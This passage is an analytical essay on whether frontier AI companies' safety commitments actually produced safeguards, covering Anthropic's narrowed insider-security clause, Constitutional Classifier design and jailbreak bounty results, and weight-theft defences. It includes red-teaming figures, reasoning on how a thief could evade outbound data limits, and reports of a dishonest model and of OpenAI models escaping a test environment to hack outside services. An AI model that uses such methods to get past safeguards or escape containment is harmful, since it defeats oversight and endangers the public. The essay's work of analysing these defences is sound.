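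In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht gave an economic reason to expect the same outcome. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, they wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns, so even a company that started out caring about safety would come under pressure to maximize profit.

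### The insider clause

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security half of the standard.

Under version 2.1 of the policy, in force from March 31, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk". The only exception was for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic promised controls against "basic insider risk", which it defined as the risk from people who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It also excluded people who can request such access and anyone compromised by a state. Anthropic made the change in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which the main text of both versions lists among the attackers that the standard covers.

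The change matters most for an engineer who works with the weights and decides to steal them, alone or for a criminal gang. The new wording no longer covers that engineer. The old wording did, although the word "most" gave Anthropic some leeway.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. For weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so it judged that they added little to the risk. At its threshold for automated AI research, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require a theft. The argument about weapons is reasonable as a claim about likelihood, but having few possible thieves doesn't make a theft less harmful, because a single thief could publish the weights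 and give everyone an unguarded model.

In his essay on the rewritten policy, Karnofsky recalled that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others aimed for a lower standard, which he describes as achievable but not very ambitious. This closely fits the critics' account, because the company was unlikely to meet the stricter reading by the deadline and the revision removed that reading.

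The stricter wording may still have been useful, because engineers who believed in it until May 14 may have worked harder, and the revision could not undo what they had built. But the revision weakens the claim that the safeguards came in time, because the standard Anthropic said it met on May 22 was the narrower one.

### Disputes over what a rule covers

The new wording soon caused an argument. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Habryka pointed out that the standard covers corporate espionage teams and that Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that an executive at one of those companies could order staff with physical access to the machines to extract the weights. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that Anthropic applied ASL-3 everywhere it deployed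 its models. Clinton later told Habryka that the May revision dealt with the concern.

Karnofsky agreed that the scenario was out of scope, because he counted people at a partner company with authorised access as insiders. Habryka had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. He thought readers would expect the exception to cover 50 to 100 people, and that Karnofsky's definition could expand it to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted thousands of people at partner companies had such access, but said he would push for clearer wording. Habryka complained that six months after Anthropic declared it met the standard, outsiders still could not tell whom the standard was supposed to stop. He didn't call Anthropic's choice reckless, and he put the chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year at about 6%.

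Gallagher describes similar disputes at other developers. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Gallagher argues that the rating should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, each concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

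Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to protect against a dangerous capability that it could not rule out. OpenAI's reading of its own framework reverses that burden of proof. If the reading is correct, OpenAI needs no misalignment safeguards until a model shows an ability that the company cannot reliably measure. Poor tests led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 early, but they could let OpenAI postpone a safeguard indefinitely.

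xAI's case involves a plain number. The company published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. It set a limit on dishonesty: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. Nobody could have built much in response to a rule that was a week old, so the first release is poor evidence about early work. It does show that xAI would not let the limit hold up that launch. The later score might mean that the company had started training its models to stay under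 the limit, but one result is too little to go on.

The dispute at Google was over testing. The company had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and that Google had also run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, and Gallagher suspects that the new Deep Think was already running on that model. If so, Google may have done the testing on time but published the results late.

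### Preparing for ASL-4

The next level of Anthropic's policy is a better test of the critics' view, because the company had promised protections it did not yet know how to build.

In 2023, Anthropic committed to defining warning tests for ASL-4 before it trained any model that needed ASL-3. Greenblatt estimated about a 60% chance that it would write specific ASL-4 tests and protections within two years if ASL-3 didn't arrive first, and Habryka roughly agreed. Anthropic dropped this commitment on March 31, 2025, less than two months before ASL-3 took effect. It said that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in levels, and that it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

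The newsletter Obsolete reported the change in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025). A company spokesperson told the newsletter that Anthropic had a defined process for revisions and was rigorous about them. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against both of its higher thresholds before releasing it, but it had not published the promised warning tests or said what ASL-4 protections would be.

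The March 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required at least enough security to protect against state-level thieves for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It called the policy's safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Less than a year later, Karnofsky wrote that he saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. To be ready, Anthropic would have to pause development, possibly for years, or prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

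According to Karnofsky, staff no longer had the urgency and focus they had shown before ASL-3. The goals for ASL-4 seemed daunting and abstract. The company could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or it could improve its security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

A deadline motivates people only if an early start helps them meet it. Suppose that a year of work by a large team raises the chance of meeting ASL-3 on time from 40% to 80%, but raises the chance of being able to stop state hackers on time from 1% to 2%. The work is then 40 times as likely to prevent a missed deadline in the first case. Managers can also avoid a pause with less effort by judging that the model is below the threshold or by revising the rule. Either takes a few people a few meetings, so the harder the requirement, the more work the company avoids.

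Karnofsky described feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wished it were not in that position. The rule that had brought in ASL-3 early now added to the pressure. Anthropic could be cautious about Claude Opus 4 because the protections were ready, but at the next threshold the same uncertainty about a model's abilities would have required it to stop.

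Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy, so he had a motive to describe the old one as harmful. But he also admitted that commercial consequences weighed on his employer's judgments about danger, which could embarrass the company. His account leaves room for another explanation of the lost urgency. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and if his colleagues expected the requirement to disappear, they had little reason to work towards meeting it, regardless of its difficulty.

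### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic dropped the requirement in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. It moved security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" into a column of recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following them unilaterally. Beside them it listed what it would do regardless of its competitors. For AI that greatly accelerates AI research, these commitments included exploratory security projects and thorough logging of its internal development work, but no required level of security.

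Anthropic also dropped its general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out some less prominent changes. Anthropic removed its threshold for AI that can do the work of a junior researcher, along with a commitment to argue, once that threshold was reached, that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without saying why.

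Anthropic justified the main change as a response to a collective action problem. If it paused while others carried on, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced this situation. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections.

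Habryka saw the change as confirmation of what he had been telling Anthropic's employees. In his reply to Karnofsky's essay, he recalled saying repeatedly that the company could not secure itself against state hackers, and that people should assume it would change the ASL-4 requirement before having to meet it. He said nearly all of them dismissed this, and many told him to defer to Clinton's expertise. He was recalling these conversations after the change, but part of his view was on record before it, when he called the company's security commitments "unrealistically aggressive" in the November 2025 exchange about insiders.

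He also thought the promise had misled people outside the company. When he warned that China would steal any powerful American model, some answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. If he is right, a promise the company was never likely to keep gave others a reason not to plan for the theft.

### Was a changeable promise worth anything?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy with its board's approval, and it had done so before. In October 2024 it decided that meeting its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer require ASL-3. It also replaced detailed ASL-3 requirements with broader standards, and it lengthened the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six because frequent tests were crowding out better ones. The same revision also tightened the policy by adding its first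 threshold for AI research.

The policy also contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions. In the original, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. In 2026, Anthropic removed the requirement without using this clause, before any rival had met the clause's condition. Karnofsky preferred an early change because he thought a last-minute one would look much more like joining a race to the bottom.

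Habryka replied that if leaders can rewrite a rule whenever they disagree with it, they will pause only if they think pausing is a good idea. But rewriting a rule is also embarrassing. Anthropic's revision brought accusations of broken promises, and Karnofsky conceded that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. That embarrassment could plausibly have outweighed the burden of meeting the ASL-3 standard, but hardly anyone thinks it could outweigh the burden of protecting against states. Even the critics do not insist that Anthropic should have kept the old rule. Mowshowitz argues that a company must answer for breaking a promise even when breaking it is right, and quotes Habryka calling the old policy unworkable.

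In version 3.0, Anthropic also committed to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and weakened only its commitment to build stronger ones in future. The critics' best evidence therefore concerns protections that nobody had built. It gives little reason to doubt that the old policy sped up development of the classifiers, since any such effect depended on what staff expected at the time. The fact that Anthropic kept the classifiers doesn't show that the policy produced them, either.

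Williams and Freund consider three courses open to Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the commitment and later rely on the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain promises it will not follow. But they worry about the example it sets, since many developers modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could now weaken their own commitments without adding the public goals and risk reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

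## Misuse classifiers: did the commitment cause them?

Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions have the fullest public record of any safeguard that a company credits to an if-then commitment. Anthropic has published how they work, how they held up against paid attackers, and when it switched them on. There is fairly good reason to think the commitment made the classifiers stronger and got them into the product, but less reason to think it made them arrive sooner, since Anthropic was already filtering for biological weapons when it made the commitment.

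### From written rules to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic builds these filters. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that sorts topics into permitted and forbidden. In the chemical weapons version, users may ask for an explanation of high-school chemistry but not for help purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted topics are meant to stop the classifier from blocking every chemistry question.

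The researchers then turn the rules into training data. They have a language model with no safety training write questions on every topic in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translate and reword these examples and add known tricks for evading filters, so the classifiers learn to recognise the content however someone phrases it. The team can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples.

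With this data they train two classifiers, both language models. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the protected model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), this second classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a set limit. For example, if the limit is 0.6 and the first three estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the user sees only the first two tokens.

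Each training answer has a single label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens, training minimises

L = λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that is small when pₜ is close to y and very large when the classifier is confident and wrong. L_text, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token and stabilises training. Because the sum covers every token, recognising a harmful answer early lowers the total penalty. During training, the researchers gradually replace the current estimate with the highest one so far, because a single estimate above the limit ends the answer when the classifier is in use.

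### Two systems in one paper

The best-known results in the January 2025 paper describe two different systems, and only one of them was usable.

The first was a prototype. In 2024 Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took part actively, and Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that they spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours on it. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted an attack that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no tester got more than six. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

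The second system covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers had given it many more examples of permitted content. It refused over 95% of attacks of kinds not used in its training, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% but refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. However, the researchers tested this version with automated attacks, not with the paid testers. At the start of 2025, Anthropic therefore had no single system that had withstood determined people and that customers could also tolerate.

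It closed much of that gap over the next few months. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the first of eight chemical weapons questions in a public challenge, but only four answered all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. The version Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks from the earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the old prototype. Anthropic still warned that its production classifiers were smaller than those used in the challenge and might be less robust.

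### The 2026 version

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a redesign in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run than the previous generation. They then added a probe as a first check, a simple calculation on the protected model's own internal activity that takes very little compute. The probe checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier. The final system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, or 3.5% as much as the previous generation.

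Cunningham and colleagues ran the redesigned classifier silently on real traffic throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. They compare this with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. But they measured 0.073% for the previous generation, so most of the drop from 0.38% came before the redesign or from measuring differently.

The gain in strength is also less certain than the saving in cost. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions. The previous generation had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found 3.7 in the new system on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal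 jailbreaks in an intermediate version, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

Once Anthropic had decided to run a classifier on every conversation with its best models, it had a commercial reason to make the classifier cheap and less annoying to customers. The 2026 work could therefore be an indirect result of the policy even if the engineers were thinking only about cost. That work also means the company gave up little when it promised in February 2026 to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones.

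### How much of an obstacle is it?

When Karnofsky listed the classifiers among the old policy's partial successes, Habryka objected. He believed someone could get past the safeguards on basically any model with about ten hours of effort, and thought it at least 75% likely that they would remain at most a moderate obstacle. Someone building a biological weapon would spend far longer than ten hours on the rest of the project. Habryka added that he had thought about the subject for only about five hours and might be wrong.

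His example involved a chemical weapon, but Anthropic's classifiers covered only biological weapons when the company activated ASL-3. One of the people behind the example confirmed this in the same discussion. They had later got past the biological filter too, using a general method that took around 40 hours, and had reported the flaw, which was then fixed.

The larger disagreement is about which jailbreaks matter. When Anthropic activated the new measures, it said they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only one question. It assumes that a novice would need dozens of detailed, correct answers over weeks or months and could not tell a good answer from a bad one. Sharma and colleagues illustrated how hard this would be with a project made up of separate steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which was the best tester's success rate, the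 chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6%. That calculation treats the steps as independent, but someone who finds a reliable way past the classifier will use it again, which is why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks.

Habryka accepted that nobody had published an easy universal jailbreak. The one the UK's AI Security Institute described took many months of work. But he thought an attacker could instead find a new jailbreak for each question. Another participant answered that this would take many failed attempts, which Anthropic's monitoring could detect. A defender of the classifiers conceded that the focus on universal jailbreaks is hard to justify against a group with its own skilled jailbreaker.

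In its safeguards report, Anthropic roughly estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. A 60-day project could then include six to twelve days of good access. Such limited access would seriously hinder someone who needs advice every time an experiment fails, but not someone who can save up questions and ask them all at once. Anthropic left the second kind of attacker out of its main analysis and said it wasn't confident about how likely such an attack was. Jailbreak testing can't settle how likely it is, because that depends on how people would use a model while building a weapon.

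Even if Habryka is right about weapons projects, the safeguard improved a great deal. Anthropic recalled that when it made its commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. By 2025, finding one took skilled people about 50 hours. The policy could have caused that improvement but done little to prevent an attack.

### Did protection come before the danger?

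| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic has filters against biological misuse on its public model |
| September 19, 2023 | The Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
| 2024 | Paid testers attack the prototype |
| January 2025 | The first Constitutional Classifiers paper appears |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 |
| After that launch | Anthropic decides to protect its next top model under ASL-3 |
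| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 |

In its original policy, the company warned that the ASL-3 requirements could become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. They took effect after 20 months, so the company had about as much time as it had planned for.

Anthropic also had warning that it was nearing the threshold. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, it judged that the model was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2, but reported that people in its trials did somewhat better on proxy tasks for weapons work when they had the model's help. It saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3, and wrote that it was speeding up work on classifiers and had already made significant progress. Anthropic had therefore done much of the work on the classifiers by the time it decided to use ASL-3 for that next model.

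Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic released the model without having determined that it crossed the threshold. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomised trial, so nobody can say whether the classifiers were early by a day or by years. It is also unclear from the dates whether Anthropic finished the classifiers early or delayed the launch until they were ready.

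The classifiers also had a narrower scope than the original policy suggested. In 2023 Anthropic promised to have experts attack its safeguards in areas including cybersecurity and extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The classifiers it launched in May 2025 blocked only help with biological weapons.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it had never applied those classifiers to the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges there from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later had one of its models search the transcripts for harmful biology, and staff who read a selection of the flagged exchanges found no clearly concerning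 misuse.

The 2023 policy required automated detection and logging for internal research use, but the 2024 revision replaced such detailed requirements with broader standards. A checklist might have led someone to look at the contractor platforms, although companies also miss items on checklists.

### What the policy changed

Sharma and colleagues tied their project to the policy in a footnote, describing the work as part of Anthropic's commitments to act early against misuse. They wrote this before ASL-3 was in force and a year before the company had to defend dropping its pause commitment. But the project might have happened without the policy, and any company likes to show that its policy produces research.

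Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached this level of robustness without something very much like its policy, and that researchers chose to work on the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to resist jailbreaks. He also credits the policy with the coordination between departments that a classifier needs, including deciding which customers to exempt and making sure that cloud companies selling access to Claude ran the same filters.

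The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might weaken the protection. Karnofsky expects that without the policy, some teams would have prioritized the work, others wouldn't have, and the protection would have been weak. He also noticed that after the launch, colleagues who proposed changes to the classifiers often pointed out that the company would have to explain the changes in its next safeguards report.

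The success reflects well on Karnofsky, whose job was to help carry out the policy. His explanation also supports the change he was defending when he gave it, because a company can keep a shared public goal after dropping the threat to pause. He began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after it took effect and joined full-time in January 2025, the month the paper came out. He could watch the departments work together to launch the classifiers, but the researchers had probably chosen the project before he arrived.

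Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) is better evidence about that earlier choice, because the company published it two months before the policy. Anthropic was already worried that someone could extract many pieces of expert-level information and chain them together, the same worry that later led it to focus on universal jailbreaks. It expected such risks to become real in two to three years, and it had a list of further protections to try. A company acting on that forecast alone would have wanted strong filters by about mid-2025, when Anthropic activated them.

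The policy added a test that the filters had to pass. In 2023 Anthropic committed to have world-class experts attack its safeguards, probably for at least many dozens of hours per topic, and fail to extract seriously dangerous help. The policy listed classifiers only as an extra layer on top of training the model to refuse. Refusal training could hardly have passed the test while universal jailbreaks were so easy to use, and classifiers became the main defence. The prototype, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, is also a sign of the policy's influence. It makes more sense as a first attempt to find out whether any filter could meet the standard than as an attempt at a moderate filter that customers would accept, although researchers do sometimes build impractical prototypes out of curiosity.

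The threshold also seems to have determined which models got the stronger protection. Anthropic had a usable classifier by January 2025 but released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 the following month. In May it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and left the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, under ASL-2. Anthropic's staff had the same fears and tools in both cases, but they treated the two models differently because they judged only Opus 4 to be near the threshold. Without a policy, they might still have protected the more dangerous model first, but they would have had no agreed point at which the protection was required.

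If the policy did save time, it most likely did so in the four months between the paper and the launch. The research existed by then, the next model was on its way, and the remaining work required the cooperation that Karnofsky saw for himself. In the 16 months before the paper, Anthropic acted as one would expect of a company that was going to improve its filters anyway, though perhaps to a lower standard.

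Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" that the goal deserved all the energy it got. He does not count AI help for novice weapon-makers among the highest-stakes dangers, but he thinks Anthropic gained skills it will need against other kinds of misuse. If the policy moved researchers from other work to classifiers, it delayed that work, and Anthropic has not said what the work was.

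## Weight security: commitment or fear of theft?

Weight security protects Anthropic itself, whereas a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens mostly protects people who will never pay the company. Anyone who copies the weights has the product Anthropic sells without having paid to train it. Anthropic had this strong reason to guard its weights before it wrote a safety framework, and would still have it without one.

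This makes it harder than usual to estimate when the safeguards would have arrived without the commitment. The estimate was easier for the classifiers because hardly any customers wanted such a strong filter. That argument fails for weight security in general, but it may work for any controls that go beyond what a company would normally install to protect its business.

### The controls of May 2025

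When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it reported more than 100 new security controls and described a few in detail. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval on the spot. The permission expires automatically. Someone who hijacks a single account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

Company devices also run only approved software, a practice called allowlisting, which stops simpler kinds of malware. Engineers must cryptographically sign their changes to code repositories that hold weights or security systems, and some changes need extra reviews. Claude helps with the routine reviews to save engineers time. Finally, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the computing environments where the weights are kept.

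Anthropic wrote that two-person approval, allowlisting and the stricter handling of code changes follow what other security-conscious organisations do. It called only the outbound limits "more unique" to protecting weights. Much of the rest, such as encryption, central logging and decoy systems that lure intruders, is familiar to any security professional. Anthropic also held certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which business customers often expect. A growing company that sells to large businesses would have adopted most of these measures eventually, so the policy could have affected only how soon Anthropic adopted them.

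Two-person approval looks like a better candidate for the policy's influence because Anthropic applied it specifically to weights, although the company already had the idea. In a footnote, Anthropic refers readers to a July 2023 post about the control, from two months before the policy took effect and the same month as the White House pledges. Elsewhere it mentions its "continued use" of the control, so some version was probably running before the ASL-3 work was finished. The policy may still have sped up the automated system.

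The staffing figures are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic had expected the standard to occupy 5 to 10% of its employees, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles. It might have landed just above the low end of that range because it hired to meet the standard, or because it had based the forecast on hiring it already planned.

### How limits on outbound data work

The weights of a large model fill enormous files, so limits on outbound data rates make them slow to steal. If a model's weights occupy 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes, and data can leave at only 1 megabyte per second, copying the weights out takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The table shows the time at other speeds and compares it with the time needed to steal 10 megabytes of source code.

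| Outbound limit | 1 terabyte of weights | 10 megabytes of code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 1 second |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 10 seconds |
| 0.1 megabytes per second | 116 days | 100 seconds |

The limit helps if copying the weights takes longer than the company needs to notice and stop it. For weights of size S and a detection time D, the limit has to be below S/D. If Anthropic's security staff needed three days to notice and stop the copying, a limit just under 3.9 megabytes per second would be enough to protect 1 terabyte.

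A thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, perhaps with some loss of quality, would need only 18 hours at that speed, so the limit would have to drop to just under 1 megabyte per second. A thief who finds ten routes out, each with its own limit, can take the weights ten times as fast, so the company has to cap the total rate across all routes.

Customers need little of this capacity, because text is small. A service that sends out 500 answers a second, at 2 kilobytes each, uses 1 megabyte per second. The company's other transfers, such as backups, research data and new models sent to another data centre, need exceptions to the outbound limits, and a thief can try to use those exceptions too. In May 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its security controls. It called its outbound limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low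 enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult.

To set any limit on outbound data, Anthropic had to find out what was leaving its systems and why, which immediately improved its ability to detect intruders. It described the limits as a forcing function for this.

The last column of the table shows why these limits are better evidence about the policy than the other controls. They do almost nothing to protect source code, training methods or business plans, which a thief can copy out in seconds. Outbound limits would therefore be less useful to a company worried about trade secrets in general than to one that had promised to protect its weights. But the weights are also worth a great deal to a rival, so a purely commercial company might have built the limits too.

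### Karnofsky's mixed verdict

Karnofsky believes the policy led Anthropic to expand its security capacity more aggressively, concentrate more on weights, and "certainly" put more work into outbound limits. In his essay on the rewritten policy, he recalled a concerted company-wide effort focused on a few measures, above all the outbound limits.

He is confident only that the extra capacity was good. He considers the outbound limits a reasonable but debatable bet. He worries that these priorities left too little effort for the "unsexy" side of security, the many small repairs that protect against all sorts of attack. If he is right, the commitment led to earlier limits by delaying repairs that may have been more useful.

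Karnofsky's evidence on staffing is more concrete but second-hand. He told 80,000 Hours that immediately after Anthropic adopted the policy, its security team said it could not comply without more people, and got them. He had not yet joined the company and was recalling what he believed it had said publicly. His account is consistent with Amodei's remarks in November 2023 about hiring for ASL-3. If it is accurate, the security team used the commitment to get more staff, as supporters had hoped. But the team might have got them a few months later anyway by citing the threat of espionage.

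Karnofsky's criticism is in some ways better evidence for the policy's influence than his praise. A company guided only by fear of theft would presumably have strengthened whatever thieves were most likely to attack. Anthropic instead put a lot of work into one experimental control that, in Karnofsky's view, the narrower reading of its own standard probably didn't require. Colleagues who thought the standard covered sophisticated employees with access to the weights had more reason to build it. One would expect such uneven effort from people trying to satisfy a written requirement they understood differently, although engineers sometimes also pursue a clever idea for its own sake.

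Karnofsky has also come to doubt that weight theft was the right thing to emphasise. The model that triggered ASL-3 might have helped a lone amateur build a biological weapon. He told 80,000 Hours that such a person was unlikely to steal the weights, retrain the model and run it on their own machines. Anyone with the resources to do all that probably has an easier way to get a weapon.

Karnofsky also raised an objection about theft by states. Suppose ten companies have similarly capable models and three of them become impossible to steal from. A government that wants such a model will steal it from one of the other seven, so the public gains almost nothing until all ten are secure. The three secure companies still gain a lot, because their own models are protected while their rivals' are not. If Karnofsky is right, self-interest justifies a single company's spending on weight security better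 than public safety does, which favours fear of theft as the explanation.

He contrasted this with protection against sabotage, such as someone secretly altering a model to serve their own interests. Three trustworthy models out of ten are far better than none, and a company that can prove its model hasn't been tampered with can win customers from those that can't. By July 2025 he was considering shifting emphasis towards protection against sabotage.

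### OpenAI's fear of spies

OpenAI tightened its security in the same months, and the people who described the changes attributed them to espionage. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a July 2025 Financial Times report in which unnamed people close to the company described stricter control of sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the work had been going on since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

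McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that, among other changes, OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners, moved proprietary technology to computers not connected to the internet, and restricted which employees could see important algorithms or discuss them in shared spaces. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that a spokesperson denied the company was responding to any specific breach and said it was investing heavily to lead the industry.

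OpenAI also began to block outside connections unless someone had approved them, according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI Tightens Security Measures Amid Espionage and DeepSeek Allegations*. This rule closely resembles Anthropic's outbound limits, since both control what can leave a protected system. If OpenAI adopted it out of fear of competitors, Anthropic might have built its limits for the same reason. Both companies were also doing this work in the first half of 2025, when DeepSeek's success had given American developers a new reason to worry about Chinese rivals.

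One weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI also had a safety framework and may have done some of the security work with it in mind. The measures also don't match the complaint about DeepSeek very well. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained its model on data from ChatGPT, a technique called distillation. A rival can collect such data by asking the public product questions, which fingerprint scanners don't prevent. The release seems to have mattered because it made OpenAI's leaders take their rivals more seriously. Where staff had already designed the controls, that could have been enough to get them approved.

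A year later OpenAI tightened security again, and this time it cited its framework as one of the reasons. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company's models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services. In August OpenAI announced closer monitoring, better-isolated test environments and fewer exploitable weaknesses. It expected these measures to add an average of 20% to the computing cost of parts of its training.

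OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also rated Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating committed the company to pause development while it worked on further protections. Either the embarrassment or the commitment might have been enough to prompt the new measures, and they came so close together that outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The measures are designed mainly to contain a model, though better isolation and fewer weaknesses should also make theft harder.

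### Google's recommended levels

Google DeepMind's security promise is more detailed than its first one but less demanding than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's first framework allowed the company to add other measures, such as more precise tests, instead of pausing. Google DeepMind (2025) then recommended a security level for each of its capability thresholds.

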